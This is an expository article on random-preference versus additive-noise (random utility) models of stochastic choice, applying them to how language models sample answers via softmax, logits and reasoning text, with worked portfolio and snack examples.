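# Random Preference and Random Utility Models of Stochastic Choice in Language Models

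## What are the two accounts of random choice?

Stochastic choice theory, a branch of economics and mathematical psychology, studies choosers who do not always pick the same thing from the same options. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) note in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* that when experimenters offer people the same pair of gambles twice within a short time, switching rates of 15 to 30 per cent are common. Language models vary too, because they normally produce answers by sampling from a probability distribution over possible next words.

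*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses a choice between two portfolios as an illustration. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. Portfolio B has a higher expected return, 12 per cent, but is riskier, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The chooser must reply with A or B only. If a language model were asked this question a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, it might answer B seventy times and A thirty times.

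Two accounts can explain these answers. In the first, the model has a single fixed valuation that puts B somewhat above A, but noise in each comparison reverses the answer three times in ten. In the second, the model behaves as if it adopted a complete attitude to risk each time it was asked, usually a bold one and sometimes a cautious one, and then followed it without noise. No number of answers to this one question can distinguish the two accounts.

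### Orderings, utilities and lotteries

The choice probability P(a,b) is the chance that a chooser picks a from a menu of only a and b. In the example, P(B,A) is 0.7. An ordering is a complete and consistent ranking of the options, so if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options higher in the ranking. Every finite ordering has infinitely many utility functions, because the numbers can change without changing their order. An ordering alone therefore carries no information about how much better one option is than the next.

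Much of the theory concerns lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible payoffs with a probability for each, such as a 50 per cent chance of €120 and otherwise nothing. Expected utility theory supposes that the chooser attaches a utility u(x) to each payoff x, weights each utility by its probability, adds them up, and takes the lottery with the highest total. The shape of u determines the chooser's attitude to risk. If u(x) is simply x, the lottery above scores 60 and a certain €50 scores 50, so the chooser takes the lottery. If u(x) is the square root of x, the lottery scores about 5.5 and the certain €50 scores about 7.1, so the chooser takes the €50. Economists call the second chooser risk averse.

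### A fixed value plus noise

The additive-noise model gives every option a a fixed value v(a). At each choice it adds a random term e(a), drawn independently for each option from the same distribution, and the highest total wins:

U(a) = v(a) + e(a)

For a pair of options this gives

P(a,b) = Pr[v(a) + e(a) > v(b) + e(b)] = F(v(a) − v(b)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the values are equal. Only the gap between the values matters. Theorists give the name Fechner model to any model in which P(a,b) is an increasing function of the gap between two fixed values, whatever the origin of the function.

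Two noise distributions dominate the literature. Noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve also known as the double exponential, yields the logit model:

P(a,b) = exp(v(a)/τ) / [exp(v(a)/τ) + exp(v(b)/τ)]

Here τ sets the size of the noise. This is the softmax formula, which language models also use to turn internal scores into probabilities for the next word. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ gives the probit model, P(a,b) = Φ((v(a) − v(b))/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

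Logit and probit are hard to tell apart using choices between pairs. A 70 to 30 split implies a value gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, under logit with τ = 1, and about 0.74 under probit with σ = 1, though the units differ. If a beats b and b beats c, each 70 per cent of the time, logit predicts that a beats c in 84.5 per cent of choices and probit predicts 85.3 per cent. An experimenter would need thousands of repetitions to detect that difference.

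### An ordering drawn afresh

The random-preference model has no noise term. It starts from a fixed probability distribution over complete orderings. At each choice the chooser draws one ordering and takes whichever available option stands highest in it, so that

P(a,b) = the total weight of the orderings that rank a above b.

*Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* (Wilcox, 2007) describes the chooser as having an urn full of preference parameters. At each trial, the chooser draws one parameter, uses it to evaluate both options exactly, and puts it back.

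We can illustrate the urn by adding a third portfolio, C, with a guaranteed return of 2 per cent. The variances are 100 for A, 400 for B and zero for C. In this invented case, the urn holds three values of k, which measures dislike of risk. Each draw selects one value of k, and a portfolio's value is then its expected return minus k times its variance.

| Weight in the urn | k | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ordering |
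|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.010 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | B, A, C |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | A, B, C |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 | C, A, B |

Adding up the weights gives P(B,A) = 0.7, which is the split in the original question, along with P(A,C) = 0.8 and P(B,C) = 0.8. A logit model can match the first two figures, but the value gaps it needs to do so imply that P(B,C) is about 0.90. The two accounts can therefore give different probabilities when there is more than one pair, though this depends a good deal on which pairs are compared.

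For lotteries, theorists usually require more of each drawn ordering than that it be a consistent ranking. In random expected utility, every ordering in the urn must obey expected utility theory, and only the function u varies from draw to draw. *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) characterizes the patterns of choice probabilities that such a chooser can produce. An additive-noise model can also be built on expected utility, by computing the expected utility of each lottery and adding independent noise to it, but this chooser obeys the theory only on average. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that the noisy utilities at any single moment violate expected utility theory with probability one. The theory requires the values of different lotteries to be related in specific ways, and independent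 noise disrupts those relationships.

### Trembles

Some randomness may have nothing to do with the options. A person's attention lapses, or a finger hits the wrong key. Choice theorists call this a tremble and usually give it a constant probability ω, with a coin flip deciding the choice whenever it happens. In the form that Wilcox uses,

P(a,b) = (1 − ω) × P*(a,b) + ω/2,

where P* is the probability that either of the main accounts supplies when no tremble occurs. A tremble pulls every probability towards one half but never past it, so it cannot reverse which option the chooser picks more often.

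Trembles alone are a poor explanation of a 70 to 30 split. A chooser who firmly prefers B would produce that split by trembling 60 per cent of the time, but the same rate would apply to every choice, so the chooser would get even the most obvious ones wrong three times in ten. Loomes and colleagues treat pure errors as real but rare, and as a supplement to either account. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) includes a tremble for a slightly different reason, which is that language models often refuse to choose between two options, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random.

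### Where the accounts come from

The noise account grew out of the study of the senses. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner investigated how people tell apart weights, lights and sounds that are nearly equal. The same person gives different answers to such comparisons on different trials. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) extended the idea to things with no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer that fluctuates around a usual level, and that the observer chooses the specimen with the stronger reaction at that moment. In Case V, the simplest version of the theory and the same as the probit model above, the fluctuations are normal, equal in spread and uncorrelated, and the share of times one specimen is chosen over another is converted into a distance on a scale.

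In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed the Choice Axiom, which requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Unlike Thurstone's account, it makes no assumptions about inner reactions. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) describes how closely the two accounts are related. Luce had already noticed that the axiom and Thurstone's Case V make almost identical predictions for pairs. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley then showed that replacing Thurstone's normal noise with double exponential noise reproduces the axiom exactly, for menus of any size. Yellott added that other noise distributions also reproduce it for pairs alone, but only the double exponential does once experiments include menus of three. Daniel McFadden, who made the logit model a practical tool in economics, recalled in Access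 Magazine that the method drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak.

The other account also goes back to Marschak. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a discussion paper published in 1960, studied probabilities over whole orderings. In 1963 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, in *Stochastic models of choice behavior*, derived testable consequences of several probabilistic models, and Loomes and colleagues credit them with proposing the random-preference approach. Experimenters then gave the approach less attention for some time. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, returned to it as a third option beside two recent models of error. They argued that the same underlying theory of choice can yield very different predictions depending on where one puts the randomness.

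### Two meanings of "random utility"

The term "random utility model" can refer to either account or to both, which causes misunderstandings. In the broad sense, it means any model in which the chooser maximises a utility function that varies at random, so it covers both accounts. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports that applied economists use the term for the additive model, while many theorists reserve it for random preferences, because additive noise produces violations of the axioms that each drawn utility should satisfy. Chawla and colleagues reserve it for fixed scores plus independent noise, and contrast such models with their own mixture of orderings.

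From here on, "additive-noise model" has the narrow sense of fixed values plus independent, identically distributed noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid note that, with finitely many options, one can write any random utility model as fixed values plus random terms if those terms may be correlated. Without the independence requirement, the additive form would therefore include models that draw an ordering at random. Thurstone recognized in 1927 that the terms might be correlated, since an observer in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting specimens at once. Even with independent noise, the two accounts can make the same predictions for some sets of choices.

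### What a 70 to 30 split would measure

Under additive noise, the split measures strength of preference relative to the noise. The further P(B,A) rises above one half, the further B's value exceeds A's. In logit units, a 70 to 30 split means a gap of 0.85, and a 95 to 5 split means a gap of 2.94, about three and a half times as large. Multiplying all the values and the noise scale by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes explicit for the logit case. The split therefore can't distinguish a weak preference with little noise from a strong preference with a lot of noise.

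Under random preference, the split measures only how often each kind of ordering is drawn from the urn. In the invented portfolio case, the bold draw puts B four points ahead of A and the most cautious draw puts A five points ahead of B, so neither is close to indifferent. A split of 95 to 5 would mean fewer cautious draws, but the preference within each draw would be just as strong.

It is unsettled whether the splits in people's choices track the strength of their preferences. Webb and colleagues cite classic experiments in which choice probabilities do vary with utility, but also a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, who found no significant relation between the gap in expected utility and the likelihood that a participant switched answers. This null result is some evidence against the noise account, but Agranov and Ortoleva had to estimate the utilities, and errors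 in their estimates could hide a real relation.

Researchers on language models have so far tended to pick one account and build on it. Buchanan and Foster treat a model's internal scores as utilities and the gaps between them as differences in utility. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of willingness to pay, considers a statistical model that would let the utilities vary, but rejects it because it assumes that a single language model's varying answers reflect sampling noise around one set of utilities. The second account denies this assumption. Chawla and colleagues suspect that training on text by millions of authors with incompatible values leaves many perspectives in a single model, any of which may appear in a given answer.

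Both accounts describe a language model's choices as if an urn of preferences or a source of noise had produced them, without claiming that the model contains either. Chawla and colleagues explicitly claim only that a model's choices look as if preference orderings had generated them. Thurstone was just as careful about people, calling the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". The difference between the accounts still matters in practice. Someone who asks for advice on a portfolio usually asks once. If the noise account is right, that person gets a slightly unreliable report of a single valuation, and asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer is a sensible remedy. If the model draws its preferences, the person gets either bold or cautious advice, and taking the majority answer discards whichever is less common.

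## When do the two accounts predict the same choices?

If nothing is known about the options on a finite list except their names, any additive-noise model of choices from that list can be rewritten as a random-preference model with exactly the same choice probabilities. This result goes back to Block and Marschak. Suppose we add a noise term to the utility of every option on the list, including options missing from the current menu. The totals then rank the whole list from highest to lowest (ties have probability zero if the noise is continuous), and choosing the available option with the highest total is the same as following that ranking. Each draw of noise therefore produces an ordering, and the random-preference model assigns each ordering the probability that the noise produces it. Including noise terms for absent options doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the terms are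 independent across options.

### A logit model rewritten as an urn

Suppose a logit model gives the options a, b and c weights of 4, 2 and 1, where an option's weight is exp(v/τ). From the full menu, the chooser takes a with probability 4/7, b with 2/7 and c with 1/7. With Gumbel noise, knowing which option ranks first doesn't change the probabilities for how the others rank against each other. The probability of the ordering abc is therefore the probability that a ranks first, 4/7, times the probability that b ranks above c, 2/3. The same method gives the probabilities of the other orderings.

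| Ordering | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 |
| acb | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 |
| bac | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 |
| bca | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 |
| cab | 1/7 × 4/6 | 0.095 |
| cba | 1/7 × 2/6 | 0.048 |

The orderings that put a above b are abc, acb and cab. Their probabilities add up to 8/21 + 4/21 + 2/21 = 14/21, or 2/3, and the softmax formula also gives 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The urn's probabilities match the softmax formula for the other pairs too (2/3 for b over c, 4/5 for a over c) and for the full menu. A probit model converts in the same way, except that the six ordering probabilities require numerical integration.

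So a chooser with fixed values and Gumbel noise gives the same choice frequencies as a chooser with no fixed values who draws from these six orderings. About once in 21 draws, the ordering is cba, the reverse of the values. This is a large error on the noise account and an unusual taste on the random preference account.

### Why the conversion fails in the other direction

Many urns give choice probabilities that no model with independent, identically distributed noise can match. Additive noise limits how the probabilities for different pairs can relate, because the value gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, and a larger gap can never make the choice less lopsided.

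Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from a snack-food experiment by John Clithero. Taken together, the participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 per cent of the time. An additive-noise model has to place KitKat above M&M's and M&M's above Fruit Snacks. The gap between KitKat and Fruit Snacks is then the widest of the three, so KitKat should win that comparison at least 84 per cent of the time (the requirement called strong stochastic transitivity). An urn matches all three figures easily:

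| Ordering | Weight |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 0.58 |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 0.23 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 0.16 |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 0.03 |

These choices are pooled across people, so orderings may vary only from person to person, with each person keeping one throughout. As Si points out, a 60 per cent share can mean that everyone picks an option with probability 0.6, or that 60 per cent of people always pick it. The algebra is the same either way, but only repeated choices by one chooser are evidence about whether that chooser's own preferences vary. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, examined repeated choices by 26 people from two earlier experiments. Four had choice frequencies that some distribution over orderings can produce but additive noise cannot, because they violate even weak stochastic transitivity.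 Some of the four may be accidents of sampling, since when a true probability is close to one half, the observed frequency will often fall on the wrong side of one half in a limited number of trials.

All this depends on the noise being independent, since correlated noise can reproduce the choices from any urn. In the snack case, we can score each snack 3, 2 or 1 in every draw according to its rank, then treat its average score as the fixed value and each draw's difference from that average as the noise. This reproduces the choices exactly, but the three noise terms always sum to zero, so they can't be independent. The fixed values also mean very little. Fruit Snacks has a higher average than M&M's (1.81 against 1.74) but loses to it 58 per cent of the time.

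Choices among unstructured options can therefore rule out additive noise without ruling out random preference, but never the reverse, because whatever fits additive noise also fits the equivalent urn. Random preference can still be falsified. Si considers a chooser who takes a over b 90 per cent of the time, b over c 90 per cent of the time, and a over c only 60 per cent of the time. At most 10 per cent of draws can put b above a, and at most 10 per cent can put c above b, so at least 80 per cent must rank a above c, and no urn can produce the 60 per cent. (Si would attribute such a pattern to a and c being hard to compare.) With larger menus, the Block–Marschak inequalities specify exactly which patterns an urn can produce. Data that violate any of these limits also count against additive noise.

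### What has to be added

Testing either account requires assumptions beyond its basic definition. The noise account needs assumptions about the noise terms, namely that they are independent and share a distribution, perhaps a specific one such as the Gumbel. The random-preference account needs limits on which orderings the urn may contain, since an unrestricted urn can hold orderings with nothing in common. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to act as a staunch republican or a committed socialist. This politician fits the random-preference model perfectly, though Ok and Tserenjigmid doubt that anyone would call the behaviour rational.

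Ruling out an ordering of a, b and c is hard to justify when they are only letters, but easier when the options are related because one dominates another, one is a mixture of two others, or two lotteries share a part that should not affect which is preferred.

The logit example shows how much the relation between the two accounts can change when one option is a lottery over the others. Let b be a lottery that gives a or c with equal chance. An additive-noise model built on expected utility must then put b's value halfway between theirs. The weights 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, because ln 2 is halfway between ln 4 and ln 1, so the six orderings keep their probabilities. But expected utility allows only two of them, abc and cba, since an even mixture of two lotteries can't be better than both or worse than both. These two have a combined probability of about 43 per cent, so the other 57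 per cent of draws are orderings that no expected-utility chooser could hold. From the full menu, the logit chooser takes b two times in seven, whereas a random-expected-utility chooser never takes it, ties aside. The logit model can still be converted into an urn of orderings, but random expected utility doesn't permit that urn.

### Different urns, identical choices

Under the random-preference account, choice probabilities may not determine which orderings the urn contains when there are four or more options, even if a researcher knows those probabilities exactly for every possible menu. *Revealed preference domains from random choice* (Valkanova, 2024) gives the standard example, which comes from Peter Fishburn.

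| | Drawn half the time | Drawn half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 | x, y, w, z | y, x, z, w |
| Urn 2 | x, y, z, w | y, x, w, z |

The two urns share no ordering, yet they give the same choice probabilities on every menu. If the menu contains x or y, the chooser never takes w or z. Both urns give x and y equal probability when both are available, and w and z equal probability when they are the only options. The urns differ in which preference between x and y is paired with which preference between w and z. Suppose x and w are the cautious options in their pairs. Urn 1 then holds one ordering that is cautious about both pairs and one that is bold about both, while each ordering in Urn 2 is cautious about one pair and bold about the other. Choice frequencies don't reveal this pairing because no single choice involves both comparisons and the chooser draws again before the next choice.

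Four options have 24 orderings, so a distribution over them has 23 free numbers, but the 11 menus with at least two options supply only 17 free choice probabilities. With five options, the figures are 119 and 49. With three options, both figures are five, and a complete set of choice probabilities determines the distribution over orderings.

That last result needs the menu of three, however, so an experiment that offers only pairs can't produce it. In the logit urn, moving 0.048 from cba (all of its probability) to acb, and 0.048 from abc to bca, leaves all three pair probabilities unchanged. This is because equal amounts of an ordering and its reverse add equally to both sides of every pair. Only the choices from the full menu would change, with b's share rising from 0.286 to 0.333 and c's falling from 0.143 to 0.095. A list of orderings recovered from pairwise answers, whether from a person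 or a language model, may therefore be one of many that fit equally well.

Some features of the urn can still be recovered. Valkanova proves this for single-peaked orderings, in which the options lie along a line and each ordering has a favourite, with options ranked lower the further they lie from it on either side. If one urn that fits the data contains only single-peaked orderings, so does every other urn that fits. The reason is that, in single-peaked orderings, the middle one of any three options never comes last, and choice probabilities determine how often it does. If m is the middle option and l and r are the outer ones, the chance that m comes last is

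1 − P(m,l) − P(m,r) + the probability of choosing m from all three.

If this comes to zero for one urn, it comes to zero for every urn with the same choice probabilities.

Stronger assumptions can single out one urn. Valkanova cites a result by Jose Apesteguia and colleagues on single-crossing preferences. The researcher arranges the options in advance, say from safest to riskiest, and assumes that the orderings can be lined up from most cautious to boldest, so that moving along the line reverses the ranking of each pair at most once, always from favoring the safer option to favoring the riskier one. At most one such urn fits any set of choice probabilities. In Fishburn's example, if the researcher arranges the options as x, y, w, z from safest to riskiest, then of the two urns, only Urn 1 satisfies the assumption, because in Urn 2 the ordering that is bolder about one pair is more cautious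 about the other. But the researcher can't confirm the assumption from the choices alone, because Urn 2 fits them too.

### Why expected utility pins down the urn

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that choices among lotteries fit random expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions. The first is regularity. The second is that the chooser never takes a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. The third is that mixing every lottery on the menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is the random-choice version of expected utility's independence axiom. The fourth is a technical condition that the probabilities vary continuously as menus are mixed. When choices meet all four, only one distribution over expected-utility preferences can produce them.

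*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof of uniqueness for money prizes, and the case of three prizes shows how it works. Suppose the prizes are nothing, €50 and €120. Because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, the utility of nothing can be set to 0 and that of €120 to 1. Only the utility of €50, m, can then vary between draws. The chooser is offered either a certain €50 or a lottery that pays €120 with probability t and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected utility is t, so the chooser takes it whenever t is above m. As t rises from 0 to 1, how often the chooser takes the lottery traces out the whole distribution of m.

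Suppose 70 per cent of draws have u(x) = x, for which m is 0.417, and 30 per cent have the square-root utility, for which m is 0.645. The chooser never takes the lottery when t is below 0.417, takes it 70 per cent of the time when t is between 0.417 and 0.645, and always takes it when t is above 0.645. We can therefore infer the utilities in the urn from the values of t at which the choice frequency jumps, and their weights from the size of each jump.

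With four prizes, there are two unknown utilities, and the researcher has to recover their joint distribution. Each comparison of two lotteries shows how often some weighted sum of the two utilities falls below a threshold. Enough comparisons give the distribution of every such sum, and these distributions determine the joint distribution by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

Fishburn's problem does not recur here because, as Lin (2020) explains in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, a single choice from a mixture of two menus reveals two comparisons made with the same ordering. For the menus {p, q} and {p′, q′}, the mixed menu has four lotteries, each a coin toss between one item from the first menu and one from the second. An expected-utility chooser takes the mixture of p and p′ exactly when the same draw ranks p above q and p′ above q′.

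### Other theories of risk

People violate expected utility in well-known ways, so researchers may want an urn of preferences that allow for this. One candidate is weighted utility, in which each prize x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility, and the value of a lottery is

V = Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

With equal weights, the model reduces to expected utility. Lin's 2020 paper gives an example with three prizes whose utilities are 0, ½ and 1. The best and worst prizes have weight 1, and the middle prize has weight ½ or 2 with equal chance. There are two pairs of lotteries. In the good pair, the safer lottery gives the best or the middle prize with equal chance, and the riskier one gives the best prize with probability ¾ and otherwise the worst. In the poor pair, the safer lottery gives the middle or the worst prize with equal chance, and the riskier one gives the best prize with probability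 ¼ and otherwise the worst.

| Weight of middle prize | Good pair: safer, riskier | Poor pair: safer, riskier |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.83, 0.75 | 0.17, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.33, 0.25 |

With a weight of ½, the chooser takes the safe option in the good pair and the gamble in the poor pair, and with a weight of 2 does the reverse. Swapping the parts of these two rankings that lie below the middle prize produces two new preferences, one that ranks the safe option higher in both pairs and one that ranks the gamble higher in both. An even mixture of the new preferences gives the same choice probabilities on every menu of lotteries as an even mixture of the old ones. So even complete data could not establish whether this chooser ever prefers the safe option in both pairs. All four preferences respect dominance and satisfy betweenness, so neither requirement is enough to make the urn unique.

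The new preferences are not weighted-utility preferences, so it remained open whether an urn restricted to that theory would be unique. Lin proved in 2020 that it is for three prizes, provided every draw respects dominance, and suggested that weighted utility with dominance might suit researchers who want a unique answer. The 2026 paper shows that uniqueness fails with four or more prizes. Uniqueness does hold for any number of prizes under disappointment aversion, Faruk Gul's 1991 theory in which one extra parameter changes how much weight the chooser gives to outcomes better than the lottery's overall value. Lin has no general explanation for why some theories guarantee uniqueness and others don't. The number of parameters doesn't seem to decide it, because an earlier result establishes uniqueness for a theory with infinitely many.

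Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem guarantees that the urn is unique only among urns of expected-utility preferences. Lin's 2020 paper also describes an urn of weighted-utility preferences, none of which obeys expected utility, whose choice probabilities exactly match those of a random-expected-utility model. The departures from expected utility go in every direction and cancel out. A chooser could therefore satisfy all four of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions without obeying expected utility on any draw. The preferences in this urn don't take dominance into account, so the finding is less worrying for money prizes, where most of the preferences drawn presumably favour more money.

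The ambiguity would disappear if a researcher could observe how choices from any number of menus go together within one draw. Only one urn would then fit the data, whatever theory its preferences followed. For weighted utility with three prizes, Lin shows that joint choices from three pairs are enough, even without dominance. Asking a language model each question in a fresh conversation can't supply such data, because under the random-preference account every answer comes from a new draw. The researcher would have to get several answers from one draw and assume that the ordering stays the same throughout.

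## What does the way a language model samples its answer already settle?

Software adds the randomness in a language model's choices at known steps, whereas nobody can see where the randomness in a person's choices comes from. Part of the question can therefore be settled with algebra, without an experiment.

### From logits to a sampled token

A language model builds up its text from tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, adding one at each step. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula from the logit model turns these scores into probabilities:

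P(a) = exp(z(a)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The user or developer sets τ, the temperature. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, values above 1 spread it out, and at zero the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

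Suppose that after the portfolio question the logits are 3.00 for "B", 2.15 for "A" and 0 for "Both", and every other token's logit is far lower. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 68, 29 and 3 per cent. Discarding the invalid answer "Both" leaves the familiar 70 to 30 split. It doesn't change the odds between A and B, because those depend only on their own two logits. This matters in practice because Buchanan and Foster found that one model, Llama 3.1 70B, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels it was told to use.

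### The Gumbel-max identity

Softmax sampling gives exactly the same choice probabilities as adding independent Gumbel noise to every logit and taking the largest total:

U(a) = z(a) + τe(a)

To derive this, start from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a noise term falls below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Token a wins if, for every other token j, e(j) is below e(a) + (z(a) − z(j))/τ. If we hold e(a) fixed at e, the chance of this for a single j is

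exp(−exp(−e) × exp((z(j) − z(a))/τ)).

The noise terms are independent, so we multiply these chances, which adds up the exponents. We then multiply by the density of e(a), which is exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)). Its second factor is what the formula above gives for j = a, so the sum in the exponent now covers the whole vocabulary. Let K be the sum of exp((z(j) − z(a))/τ) over all tokens. We then integrate exp(−e) × exp(−K exp(−e)) over all values of e. Substituting t = exp(−e) turns this into the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K, the softmax formula.

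Some software samples this way. *FlashSampling* (2026) describes a method that adds Gumbel noise to the logits and picks the token with the largest total, which avoids computing the softmax. The noise comes from outside the model. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses Gumbel noise partly because it separates sampling from the model's internal representations. Other software draws a single random number between 0 and 1 and looks up which token's share of that interval it falls in. This method has no noise term for each option, but its answers have the same frequencies as those sampled with Gumbel noise.

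Softmax can also be derived without any noise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that random choice can come from a chooser who maximises expected reward plus a perturbation term. If that term is τ times the entropy of the choice probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, the softmax probabilities maximise the total. Such a chooser randomises on purpose, which language models seem to be bad at. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told three open-weight models to choose between two letters with equal probability and answer at once. They picked the letter named first in the instruction 66.5, 75.2 and 81.0 per cent of the time.

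### Reading logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster build their method on the Gumbel-max identity. An economist studying people has to infer utilities from choices, under an assumption about the noise, but a researcher studying an open-weight language model can record the logits directly. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logits as an observed utility index and the temperature as the scale of the noise.

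To infer a preference over portfolios from the logits, they also assume that each logit equals a constant κ times the portfolio's value, plus a term shared by all tokens in the prompt, and that κ is the same in every prompt. This assumption doesn't follow from the identity. The portfolio's value is its expected return minus β times the sum of the variance and the squared return, so β measures aversion to risk.

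On the main set of menus, the formula for value explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the logit gaps of seven open-weight models, once the effect of which portfolio came first was averaged out. That set favoured pairs with large differences in return and risk. On pairs drawn at random from the same grid, the figure fell to between 48 and 71 per cent. Some of the shortfall may arise because the formula is too simple, rather than because the models lack stable values. A perfect fit would not rule out an urn either, because the choice probabilities of an urn holding many attitudes to risk would also change smoothly with return and risk.

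### One prompt is not enough

A language model's sampler adds noise to scores, but that doesn't prove the model is an additive-noise chooser. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) already applies the additive-noise formula for human consumers, a systematic utility plus an error term, in its framework for purchases by language models, but leaves its validation to later work.

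But the identity holds for any logits, even ones chosen at random for each prompt. So it can't establish that the same values underlie the answers to different prompts, which the additive-noise model requires.

For example, no logit model with fixed values fits the choices between A, B and C from the invented urn of three attitudes to risk. A language model can match them with logit gaps of 0.85 for B over A and 1.39 for both A over C and B over C. Each answer then comes from fixed scores plus Gumbel noise, as the identity requires, even though the three portfolios have no fixed values.

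Buchanan and Foster say that stability across prompts needs testing. They note that transitivity always holds within one prompt, because logits are numbers, and that only comparisons across prompts can violate it. Their results on stability are mixed. When they reworded the question without changing the portfolios, the estimate of β for Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.0091, 0.0002 or 0.0058, depending on the wording. When offered two identical portfolios, several models put nearly all the probability on one label, so a gap between logits can reflect an option's label or place in the list as well as its value.

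Pooling answers to different prompts can also create apparent randomness. In one version of Foster's two-player game, the two actions are equivalent, and Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, chose whichever was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action was listed first half the time, so the pooled split was exactly 50 to 50. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* fits a logit model to answers collected at temperature zero. Sampling adds no randomness at that temperature, so the logit model's error term represents unobserved differences between dilemmas.

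### Answers of a single token

When a language model must answer with one token, the only random step is sampling that token from the model's output probabilities. The same prompt produces the same logits every time, apart from small variations in how a provider's computers run the model. A random-preference model can still describe the resulting frequencies as if the language model drew a preference ordering from an urn and answered according to it, but the language model doesn't actually draw one.

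This doesn't make the noise account a better description of what the logits mean. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, point out that a model's probabilities for two brands could reflect either the brands' shares among consumers with different tastes or the strength of one consumer's preference. A model could learn both from its training text. If 70 per cent of investors in that text choose B, the logits may encode that share. The answer would then reflect many investors' preferences, even though the only random event is the draw of the last token.

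### Answers after reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the sampler acts at every token of it. As *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out, the probability of an answer is then

P(answer) = Σ P(text) × P(answer given text),

summed over all the reasoning texts the model might write. In general this differs from the probability of the same answer without reasoning. The random-preference model is also a weighted sum, over orderings instead of texts, and each ordering gives an answer a probability of either one or zero.

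The two sums are equal if each text makes one answer certain and implies a coherent ranking, and if the rankings have the same probabilities whatever the menu. A text that says the investor has decades until retirement and should go for returns implies a ranking of all three portfolios. A text that only compares 12 per cent with 5 per cent gives little indication of where portfolio C ranks. Because the model reads the menu before it reasons, the menu can also change the rankings' probabilities. The algebra gives only the sum over texts, so whether the texts can be treated as rankings is an empirical question.

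The variance of a choice can be split into a part due to differences in the text a model writes before its answer and a part that remains once that text is fixed. Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose a brand of diaper 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. The total variance averaged 0.1109, and differences between texts accounted for 0.0046, or about 4 per cent. Nearly all the randomness therefore came from the answer token. But the texts were mostly short openings such as "I would choose to buy", with almost no reasoning.

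Longer reasoning has much more influence. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that in models that handle images and text, reasoning can commit the model to an answer before the answer token, leaving little or no uncertainty at that token. The study leaves open whether this holds when tokens are sampled. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each of several models the others' reasoning texts on tasks that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Which model wrote the text explained about 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy, which depends on the top answer. On two sets of questions, it explained only 13 per cent and 3 per cent of the variation in how well the ranking of all three answers matched human opinion. Most of that variation came from which model read the text.

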